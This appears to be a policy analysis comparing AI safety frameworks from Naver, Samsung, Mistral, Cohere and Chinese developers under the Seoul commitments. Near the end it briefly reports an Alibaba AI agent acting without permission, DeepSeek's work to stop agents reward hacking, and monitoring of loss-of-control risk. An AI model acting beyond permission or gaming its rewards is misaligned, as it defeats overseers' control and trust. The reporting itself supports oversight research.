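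Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. Naver defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", which is blunter than most companies' wording. It defines misuse as people using AI to develop biochemical weapons or otherwise using it against its original purpose.

To address loss of control, Naver relies on regular evaluation and sorts AI into three levels. "Hyperscale" models get no scheduled evaluation, and Naver will decide how to handle "future AI" once it exists. Frontier models, meaning the most capable ones available now or expected in the next few years, are evaluated every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Naver uses the computing power used in training as a proxy for performance, because bigger models usually perform better. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, similarly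 called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power.

Naver hasn't been clear about which level its own model belongs to. In an August blog post, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model and, in the same sentence, the third "hyper-scale" generative model in the world. The level matters because a frontier model would need testing four times a year and a hyperscale one wouldn't need any. Naver also doesn't specify which tests it would run for loss of control, what result would alarm it, or what it would do next.

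The rules on misuse are more definite, and they contain the only conditions for halting a deployment. Naver looks at what a system is for and how badly it needs safeguards:

| Purpose of the system | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until more safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

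Naver gives making biochemical weapons as an example of a special purpose. It would not release a general chatbot that could help make them until it had blocked that ability. Naver would not release a system that both had a special purpose and badly needed safeguards, though it expects such cases only "in theory".

Under its framework, Naver halts a deployment if it judges that the need for safeguards is high. Its teams are supposed to estimate the probability of harm together, but the framework doesn't define "high", so an outsider couldn't show that Naver had got it wrong. Naver isn't unusual in this, as Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

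By METR's count in December 2025, Naver's framework had five of the nine elements METR looks for, including conditions for halting deployment and a timetable for evaluations. It has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, although the Seoul pledge asks for both, and no commitment to test for a model's full abilities. Naver is also the only one of the twelve companies whose framework has no measures to protect model weights from theft.

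Naver does better on who makes decisions. Staff from different teams discuss risks, a working group chooses which ones to raise, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. On paper, this gives directors a power over releases that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found missing at Meta.

Much of the practical work described in the framework concerns Korean language and culture. Naver uses Korean datasets to test its models for bias and poor answers to sensitive questions. In April 2024 it held a red-teaming event where participants looked for seven kinds of failure, including disinformation, discrimination and illegal content. Cyberattacks are the only one of the seven that most other frameworks treat as a severe risk. Testing in Korean is worthwhile, but it gives little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

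### The 2026 version

Naver published a second version of its AI safety framework on 7 July 2026 and presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day. Song Dae-seop, who leads the company's AI safety policy, said the challenge had grown from making a single model safe to designing safe services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

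The change makes sense because Naver's services now mix its own models with other companies', and the same model can be harmless in a shopping assistant and risky elsewhere. Naver's policy is now to review products built on another developer's model, which the Seoul text doesn't clearly require.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) leaves out most of what made the first version an answer to the Seoul pledge. Naver calls the 2024 text a "Beta" and builds only on its misuse risks, dropping loss of control, biochemical weapons and the three-month evaluations. In their place, the new version lists the people to protect (users, the wider public and the businesses around Naver's services) and the harms to protect them from (physical danger, economic loss and unjust discrimination).

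The new version also has a four-part grid, but none of its outcomes is to withhold a service. In the most serious case, Naver assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating afterwards. Naver also uses its safety evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards, so it could presumably still withhold one, but it no longer describes when it would.

It's hard to tell whether the 2024 rules still apply. Naver's current copy of the first framework lists the company's AI Safety Center as its manager. That centre was only set up in March 2026, so Naver must have updated the old document this year instead of retiring it. If both versions are in force, Naver has added a layer for services and kept its conditions for halting a release. If the new version replaces the old one, Naver was among the first companies to keep the promise to publish a framework but has since dropped the most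 important parts.

Naver's oversight has since improved. Its AI Safety Center works across the whole company, the board still makes the final decisions, and Naver plans regular progress reports and advice from independent experts.

### Samsung's document

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and deals with on-device AI, which runs on a phone or appliance without sending data to a server. Samsung describes how it checks data quality and keeps records of its models. It tests each model on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and its red team attacks models to find security weaknesses. When testers find a problem, developers consider fixes such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the evaluation team plans a second assessment.

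This is ordinary product safety, and probably useful. But Samsung doesn't mention weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control, and it sets no thresholds. It also doesn't say when it would stop developing or releasing a model, while Naver's framework addresses halting a release, though vaguely.

In a March 2025 footnote, METR listed Samsung's document, along with IBM's, among the "similar documents" companies had published in response to the Seoul commitments. It later listed Samsung separately from both the twelve companies with published policies and the six with nothing. METR doesn't explain why, but it objected that IBM's document wasn't about severe risks, and the same almost certainly applies to Samsung's.

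On its *AI Ethics* page, which it updated in June 2026, Samsung says it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge and presents the framework as part of fulfilling that pledge. The page doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This is odd, because the commitments ask signatories to publish a framework and the Business Pledge doesn't. Whoever wrote the page may have confused the two pledges, which have similar names and date from the same week, or Samsung may think it made only the easier promise.

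Samsung can fairly argue that the harder commitment barely concerns it, because a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to count as frontier AI. Samsung's *The Technologies Bringing Cloud-Level Intelligence to On-Device AI* (2025) describes shrinking models as essential because phones have little memory and processing power. Samsung still promised to publish a framework, and it could have adapted the sample one METR wrote for "pre-frontier" AI.

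### The Business Pledge and the missing Korean developers

LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao had all built language models by May 2024, but none of them signed the frontier commitments. In August 2025 the Korean science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models with government support, including LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the signatory Naver. It dropped Naver in January 2026 and kept the other two.

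All four did join the Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May 2024, at the AI Global Forum, which ran alongside the summit. The only other companies that joined the pledge that day without signing the frontier commitments were Adobe and Salesforce, both American.

"The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) has the full text, which follows the summit's three themes:

- On safety, companies promise internal policies for finding and managing risks, research on evaluating models, and work on watermarks that identify AI-generated content.
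- On innovation, they promise to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, help smaller firms and train people.
- On inclusivity, they promise to support wider access to computing resources and to develop services that suit local needs.

Several of the pledge's safety promises apply only "where appropriate". It sets no thresholds, and no company promises to hold back a model. The Korea Times reported that the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, described it as a voluntary commitment to responsible development and "benefit-sharing".

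Discussions at the forum were in keeping with the text. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, from the newsletter of Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, described the discussions there and at the summit as at least as much about promoting innovation as about "hypothetical risks". Ng spoke at the forum and is a well-known sceptic of such risks, so the newsletter is not a neutral source.

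The four Korean companies that signed only the Business Pledge did not necessarily do so to avoid the harder frontier commitments. Companies could join both, as Naver, Samsung and six foreign companies did. The Business Pledge also explicitly recognises the frontier commitments and promises responsible development "in line with" them, wording that a company opposed to any association with those commitments might have objected to.

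The Business Pledge shows that all four were willing to make a voluntary promise about AI safety that week and were in touch with the Korean government about it. A general dislike of such pledges therefore can't explain their absence. They may have objected to thresholds or to promising to stop, or thought their models too weak to count as frontier AI. It is also possible that nobody asked them.

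The last possibility is more likely for KT and Kakao, which aren't on the UK government's list of summit participants, than for LG AI Research and SK Telecom, which are. The forum's Korean organisers could have brought in domestic companies that the British had never dealt with.

### The AI Basic Act

Since 22 January 2026, all six Korean companies have also been subject to the AI Basic Act, whether or not they signed anything in Seoul. They have to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label what it produces. If they offer "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in sensitive fields such as health care or hiring, they also have to manage its risks, provide human oversight and be able to explain its results.

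A separate duty in the Act is closer to the Seoul pledge. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must assess and reduce the models' risks throughout their life and report to the science ministry. Probably no Korean model is that large yet, and the Act wouldn't require the developer of one to publish thresholds or say when it would stop. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

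In its 2026 framework, Naver uses the Act's definition of high-impact AI to decide which services belong in its "special domain". Services in that domain face the strictest checks if they could seriously affect people.

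## Mistral AI, the only signatory from the European Union, and Cohere of Canada

Mistral AI and Cohere are start-ups that sell language models to businesses, and each is the only signatory from its country. In spring 2024 both chief executives were publicly sceptical, to different degrees, about the extreme risks the pledge addresses. Cohere later published a safety framework that sets those risks aside, while Mistral has not published a framework.

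### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. They released their first model with open weights that September, and Mistral soon became Europe's leading developer of open-weight models. Its December 2025 flagship, Mistral Large 3, is also open-weight and has 675 billion parameters, about as many as DeepSeek's V3.

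Mistral was about seven months old when it became influential in the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Mensch argued that the law should regulate the products but not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, made a similar case. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany (home of another start-up, Aleph Alpha) and Italy proposed that these developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties.

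The final text, agreed that December, kept binding duties but exempted open-weight developers from some of them unless their model poses "systemic risk". Two months later, Mistral released its strongest model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed some members of the European Parliament, who had heard many arguments for protecting an independent European champion of open models.

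Mensch has since become somewhat more accepting of the law. In 2025 he called it far from ideal but "workable" and didn't think it was Europe's biggest problem, according to an MLex report that the Future of Life Institute cites.

### Mensch on extreme risk

The institute also collected Mensch's remarks on extreme risk. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Business Insider quoted him as saying, "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God." He added that he was an atheist and so didn't believe in AGI. In an interview with the investor Elad Gil the same year, he called the debate about existential risk "ill defined" and short of scientific evidence. He made the same criticism of the claim that language models could help someone make a biological weapon.

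He still held this view in February 2026, when he told Le Monde that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He accused some large companies of exaggerating the danger to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. He was more worried about AI's influence on how people think and vote.

Mensch has a point about motives, since the leading companies stood to gain from the pledge, but his theory doesn't fit their lobbying well. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, and OpenAI and Meta tried to weaken the AI Act, according to the institute. Companies that wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors would have welcomed these laws. A risk may also be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit.

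### Why Mistral may have agreed

Like Naver and Samsung, Mistral has no statement in the UK government's press release, so its reasons for joining are a matter of inference.

The pledge was voluntary and left companies to judge themselves, which was close to what Mistral's allies had wanted in Brussels. A company that had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding law could sign it without changing its mind about extreme risk.

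France was also due to host the next summit, and the French government had spent political capital defending Mistral's interests. A refusal from the country's best-known AI company would have been awkward for both. Signing also put Mistral, then barely a year old, on the same list as OpenAI and Google, which probably helped it with customers and investors.

### The missing framework and the EU code

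Mistral, which is based in Paris, did not publish a safety framework by the deadline, the AI summit held in that city. METR still listed it among the signatories without a framework in December 2025, and the institute found none published by June 2026.

Mistral has made one other promise that could have led to a framework, by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires a framework and is stricter than the Seoul pledge in some respects. In the passage that METR reproduces, developers must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

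However, the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. It's unclear whether any of Mistral's models belongs in the class, though Mistral Large 3 is big enough that it might. If none does, signing the code doesn't oblige Mistral to write a framework.

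If one does, Mistral should have a framework by now, but the public might never see it. Developers have to give the framework to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. METR and the institute track published documents, so their lists can't show whether Mistral has a private framework. Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey.

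The code has not led Mistral to publish a framework, and it is unclear whether it has led to a private one. A private framework would not fulfil the Seoul pledge, because signatories promised to publish. It would still be worth having, since the European Commission has powers that the British government lacks. From 2 August 2026 the Commission could request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

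### What Aidan Gomez said in Seoul

Cohere was founded in Toronto in 2019. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, is one of the eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cohere sells to banks, telecoms companies, manufacturers and governments. Customers can run its models on their own servers, where Cohere can't see their data.

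Gomez was one of the few people quoted in the British press release to question the pledge's emphasis. He was encouraged that since Bletchley the UK and the industry had focused more on "the most pressing concerns", and he listed misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. He didn't list weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. He thought it essential to consider all possible risks but wanted to put most effort into the most likely ones.

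### Cohere's framework

Cohere (2025) announced its framework on 11 February, the last day of the Paris summit, and linked it to the Seoul commitments. The company wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

The framework itself, *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* by Cohere (2025), divides risks from a model's abilities into malicious use and harmful outputs in ordinary use. Cohere rates four examples by how likely and how severe the harm would be when a business is using the model:

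| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for a hiring manager | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to spread it | Low | High to very high |

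Cohere rates the two kinds of malicious use as unlikely because employers usually control what staff may do with company tools. It acknowledges that the risks would be different if the same models were used in a consumer chatbot.

This reasoning works for a bank's internal assistant, but Cohere has also published the weights of several models for non-commercial use, including Command R+ in April 2024. People who download those weights can use them without an employer's oversight. Among paying customers, Cohere monitors misuse only where it can see how people use its models, and leaves monitoring to customers who run the models privately.

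Cohere sets no thresholds for catastrophic risks such as help with nuclear weapons or models that copy themselves, because it considers the research too immature. Its main example is research on biological weapons. In Cohere's view, these studies examine access to information but not the other steps an attacker would have to complete, and they don't systematically compare language models with the internet.

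The point about the other steps is good, because knowing how to make a pathogen is very different from being able to make it. The complaint about comparisons is weaker, because by early 2024 both OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, had compared people using a language model and the internet with people using only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for the people using a model, which supports Cohere's doubts about the danger at the time but not its criticism of the methods.

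Later results were less reassuring. METR notes that OpenAI's o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI described its deep research system, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create them. Both systems were stronger than Cohere's models, so Cohere could still say that its own weren't dangerous, but it became harder to call the risk speculative.

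### Whether Cohere's framework meets the pledge

Cohere has a rule for deciding whether a model is safe enough to launch, which it calls its "bright line". A new model passes if tests show no significant regressions compared with the versions Cohere has already launched. The chief scientist makes the final decision, with authority delegated by the chief executive.

The rule helps prevent a new version from being more biased or easier to hack than the last one, but it can't detect a new danger. A model could become much better at helping someone make a weapon and still pass, because Cohere describes no test for that ability. The rule also doesn't establish that the earlier versions were safe.

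The pledge lets companies base their thresholds on "deployment contexts" as well as on what a model can do, so Cohere could legitimately consider who would use its models. But it still had to set thresholds and promise to stop if it couldn't keep a model below them. Cohere's rule covers only launches, and the most serious consequence it mentions is having to fix a problem before release.

METR found four of its nine common elements in Cohere's framework, the fewest of the twelve companies. The four were protection of model weights, safeguards for deployed models, accountability, and a process for updates. METR found no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment or development.

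Cohere published its safety framework on time, as it had promised, and did well on some of the pledge's lesser requirements. The framework describes the company's security in detail, with particularly strict limits on access to unreleased weights, and Cohere asked researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Democracy and Technology to review it. But Cohere didn't keep the central promise to set thresholds for severe risks. It could argue that the promise doesn't apply because its models aren't frontier AI, but the words "Frontier Model" in the framework's title weaken that argument.

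### Reluctance or honest disagreement

A company that falls short in this way may not want to limit itself, or it may sincerely believe its models don't carry these risks.

The case for sincerity is stronger for Cohere. Gomez stated his priorities on the day of the pledge, and nine months later the company published a framework that followed them, with reasons that others can check and dispute. Cohere also had a commercial interest in this view. Customers such as banks worry about leaked data and biased hiring tools, and parts of the framework read like a sales brochure for them, though the company could still be sincere.

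Mensch also seems sincere, since he has said much the same thing for two years, including to people who disagreed with him. But his scepticism doesn't explain why Mistral has published nothing, because Cohere shared some of it and still published a 19-page document setting it out.

Mistral's record is also weak on the harms that Mensch considers more important. The institute's reviewers found that its models did significantly worse than most competitors' on safety benchmarks, which test for things like bias, honesty and resistance to harmful requests. Mistral also hasn't submitted a report under the G7's voluntary scheme for disclosing safety practices, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have. If Mistral simply thought present-day harms mattered more, it would presumably want to show its work on them.

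The most likely explanation for Mistral is that it doesn't object to signing pledges but gives voluntary paperwork little priority. Thresholds would also be inconvenient for a company that publishes its model weights, as they were for Meta. The institute reports that Mistral disclaims responsibility for how others deploy the AI it builds for defence. This fits Mistral's position on the AI Act, that whoever turns a model into a product should be responsible for it. The Seoul pledge makes the developer responsible.

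Developers who sincerely believe their models are harmless still have to recheck as the technology improves. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Developers a year or two behind could later reach the same point. The institute's reviewers found little or nothing in Mistral's published risk assessments to show that it is checking whether its models have done so.

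Cohere's position needs the same updating, because its main argument in February 2025 was that the evidence was immature. The company called its framework a first version and promised to revise it as best practices developed. As of December 2025, METR's list showed no update.

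## Chinese developers that never joined: DeepSeek, Alibaba and others

Most of China's leading AI developers never agreed to the Seoul commitments. The most important are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi. Five of the seven made a similar pledge in China, the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, in December 2024, but it doesn't commit them to hold back a dangerous model.

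### The seven missing companies

None of the seven is on the UK government's list. The Future of Life Institute checked two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business, in November 2025 and marked both "Not Signed".

| Company | Main business | Models | At Bletchley? | Chinese commitments, December 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen | Yes | Yes |
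| Baidu | Search | Ernie | No | Yes |
| ByteDance | Social media, including TikTok | Doubao | No | Yes, through a subsidiary |
| DeepSeek | AI start-up | DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | AI start-up | Kimi | No | No |
| Tencent | Messaging and games | Hunyuan | Yes | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Phones | MiMo | No | No |

Alibaba and Tencent had the most contact with the summits, and Tencent attended both Bletchley and Seoul. Both companies are also investors in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, and Singer describes Moonshot as an Alibaba-sponsored start-up.

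### How close they are to the frontier

Moonshot has the strongest claim to be building frontier AI. On 16 July 2026 it launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Within a day, K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It was the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). In August, the British think tank Chatham House reported in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) that K3 came third on the Vals Index, a ranking of language models, behind two Anthropic models.

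Such rankings can change within weeks, and web design isn't one of the abilities that safety frameworks cover. American officials also dispute how Moonshot reached its ranking. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models", Lawfare reported in July 2026. Distillation means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The accusation matters for trade and intellectual property but much less for safety, because a model that learned to write malware through distillation can still write it.

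Evidence of the capabilities of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent comes from two sources with opposite motives. The state-owned China Daily, covering the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, reported that open-weight models from these three companies and Moonshot had narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases. The American report *Red Lines* (2026), which treats Chinese AI as a growing threat to national security, counted at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable capabilities" in areas such as coding and reasoning. These developers release their systems with open weights.

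The case is less clear for the other three. ByteDance's Doubao is one of China's most popular chatbots, though a popular chatbot is not necessarily a highly capable one. Baidu was among the first Chinese companies to release a chatbot, in 2023, but has since faced many rivals. Xiaomi only began releasing its MiMo models in April 2025, after the Paris summit, but by September 2026 it was one of the leading makers of open-weight models.

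### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, launched the commitments on 24 December 2024. It works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the research institute that later tested Chinese coding models. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the alliance.

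China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first seventeen signatories:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent
- **Language model start-ups:** DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI
- **Older AI companies:** Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- **Telecoms and security companies:** China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and 360 Security

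The English copy lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, and ByteDance as Volcano Engine, its cloud subsidiary. It is unclear whether Volcano Engine's promise covers the rest of ByteDance, including Seed, the division that develops its models.

The companies make six promises:

1. They will appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams and manage risks from development through to deployment.
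2. They will test models before releasing or updating them.
3. They will protect training data from tampering and keep customers' data private.
4. They will look for weaknesses in the hardware and software that run their models, and prepare for security incidents.
5. They will disclose their safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where its limits are and what risks it carries.
6. They will research the safety of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the results.

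### How the two texts compare

The Seoul text has more to say about severe risks, and the Chinese text has more about ordinary security.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Companies affirm it as good practice, and separately promise to assess severe risks before deployment | Red-teaming experts test every model before release or update |
| Transparency | Companies tell the public how they carry out the pledge, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Companies disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks, with no stated exceptions |
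| Risk thresholds | Companies define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain their choice and give examples | Companies define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting a model | Companies don't develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds | No promise |
| Publishing a framework | Every company promises one, due by the Paris summit | No promise, but companies "clearly outline" how they identify and reduce risks |

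The Chinese text is arguably firmer on red-teaming, since companies have to test each update as well as each new model. But for large models they prioritize general reasoning and performance in fields such as education, health care, finance and law. The text doesn't mention biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, so a company could run every listed test without learning whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

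The "baselines" are the closest the Chinese companies come to thresholds. The text doesn't define the term or require companies to explain their baselines or say what happens when a model crosses one. The Chinese wording of a 2025 version requires baselines to suit "actual needs", so a company could treat them as ordinary quality standards.

The Chinese promise to outline processes doesn't specify an audience, so a company could fulfill it with an internal manual. The Seoul pledge requires a public document.

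The Chinese text goes further in some places, committing companies to encrypt operational data, simulate attacks on their own infrastructure and take "appropriate" safety measures when they release open-source models. The last commitment is especially relevant to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish many of their models' weights. But each company decides what is appropriate, and the text doesn't specify when a company should keep weights private.

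### Singer's case for convergence

Singer argued in January 2025 that the two pledges showed Chinese and Western companies converging. Some of the pledges' wording is identical, and he thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. He also saw a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an idea before joining an international effort, as when it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before backing the Bletchley Declaration. He wrote that an international industry consensus could follow if more Chinese companies joined the Seoul pledge in Paris.

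MiniMax and 01.AI joined, but none of the larger Chinese companies followed. DeepSeek, whose sudden success had prompted Singer's article, did not join either.

Singer's stronger point is that domestic pledges can lead to regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge for industry. He says the recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A promise to a body close to the ministry may therefore matter more to a Chinese company than one to the British government, which has no power over it.

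Still, the two texts agree much more on general good practice than on what a company should do about a model too dangerous to release. Singer acknowledged this, and suggested that Beijing might see red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. His table of similarities would show a weaker match if it gave extra weight to thresholds and halting, the main reason for the Seoul pledge.

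The companies' later conduct doesn't support his argument much either. The three that made both pledges still haven't published a Seoul framework. The domestic pledge might not have made companies any keener on thresholds, though the sample is small.

### What happened to the Chinese pledge

CAICT followed up on the pledge by asking the signatories to send it details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI, CAICT pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged companies to share their own methods for evaluating risks. So CAICT wanted companies to learn from Western frameworks, although the pledge didn't require them to publish their own.

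The next version came from a different group, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks had launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit, and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that its main job was to represent China abroad. They found few signs that it would test models itself or regulate Chinese developers.

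On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the association launched a revised pledge. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps most of the December text and adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation. It also adds a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. The text is now closer to the Seoul commitments, but it still has no thresholds for severe risk and no promise to stop.

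In the December version, companies also promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the closest the text came to addressing the loss of human control. The July version dropped this promise and has no equivalent. The omission may be an accident of editing, since the association includes several people who worry publicly about catastrophic risks.

We can infer little from DeepSeek's absence from this second round of commitments, because the revised text names the association's members as its initiators and does not list companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent", which probably reads too much into it. CAICT said it would work with the companies that had signed to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. DeepSeek and other companies reportedly described that July how they had carried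 out their original promises. Such accounts could be useful, but they are not the public thresholds that the Seoul signatories promised.

The original pledge doesn't seem to have attracted many more companies. The December text called its seventeen names the "first" signatories, yet China Daily still put the number at seventeen in 2026. But thirteen Chinese companies have signed a newer set of commitments from the alliance, on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

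Testing has gone beyond what companies pledged. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. These tests may therefore cover companies that don't publish their own results.

### Why they may have stayed away

None of the seven companies appears to have explained its absence from the Seoul list. There is evidence about the circumstances but almost none about the decisions, so every explanation involves some guesswork.

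The simplest explanation is that nobody invited them. This is quite plausible for DeepSeek, at least in May 2024, when few people outside China had heard of it. Moonshot was then little more than a year old, and Xiaomi was mainly a phone maker. It is less plausible for Alibaba and Tencent, which would have been obvious choices when, by Singer's account, the organisers approached Chinese companies.

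DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines around the world in January 2025, so obscurity can't explain the company's absence after that. Less than three weeks later, Britain reopened the list and added two smaller Chinese companies. By then Premier Li Qiang had invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. DeepSeek may have had more pressing things to do, or it may have preferred not to make promises to foreign governments while its own was paying such close attention, though both explanations are conjecture.

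A preference for domestic channels is a better-supported explanation, because five of the seven made the Chinese pledge. Singer argues that ideas gain lasting legitimacy in China when they have recognisably Chinese roots. Singer and colleagues add that Beijing has traditionally preferred to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, which was not involved in the Seoul pledge. But three other companies made both pledges, so they did not treat the domestic one as a substitute. A preference for domestic channels also doesn't explain why Moonshot and Xiaomi made neither.

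The role of government guidance is harder to assess. Chinese technology companies have closer ties to the state than Western ones, and the ministry's involvement probably made the domestic pledge hard to refuse. There is no public evidence that officials told any company to stay off the Seoul list, and three Chinese companies joined it, which rules out a general ban. Officials could have privately discouraged the biggest companies, but outsiders can't verify this.

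The explanation that best fits all seven is that they had little to gain from signing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around the World AI Conference, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. A framework on biological weapons would not help them get a model past Chinese regulators. A young company looking for foreign customers might still value being listed beside OpenAI, but Alibaba and Tencent had little need for the publicity. This explanation is an inference from how the laboratories behave in general, not from anything the seven have said about Seoul.

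No company from any country has joined since February 2025, so a Chinese developer's absence today does not need an explanation specific to China. The British government may have stopped seeking new signatories.

### What they publish about severe risks

None of the seven was in METR's December 2025 count of companies with published frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute confirmed that DeepSeek and Alibaba still had not published one, and the other five do not appear to have done so either.

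Alibaba discloses more than the other developer the institute assessed. Reviewers found it more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, or behaviour their developers didn't intend. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds Qwen and its security team. When one of its AI agents acted without permission, reviewers thought the company handled the incident properly. Reporting what a model has done wrong is valuable, but it doesn't tell the public what would make Alibaba withhold a model.

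The reviewers credited DeepSeek with no comparable progress, though it has since done some relevant work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 on how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from reward hacking, or finding ways to score well without doing the task properly. The same month, it reported that Moonshot had acted to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Both efforts are narrower than a safety framework, but cyberattacks are one of the risks the Seoul signatories are supposed to set thresholds for.

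ByteDance has reportedly set up an AI data and safety department at the same level as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team, and its work includes finding, cleaning and checking the data for ByteDance's models. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. None of this suggests that the department focuses mainly on dangerous capabilities. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a "safety" department in China may have a broader job than an English reader would expect.

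People who spoke to the Asia Society argued that American chip restrictions can undermine safety by leaving Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for evaluation. That may explain why some of them run fewer expensive tests, but not why a laboratory has no safety framework, which costs little to write.

Outside organisations have filled part of the gap. Concordia AI runs a platform for monitoring frontier model risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August several models had crossed one of its key thresholds. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the near-term likelihood low.

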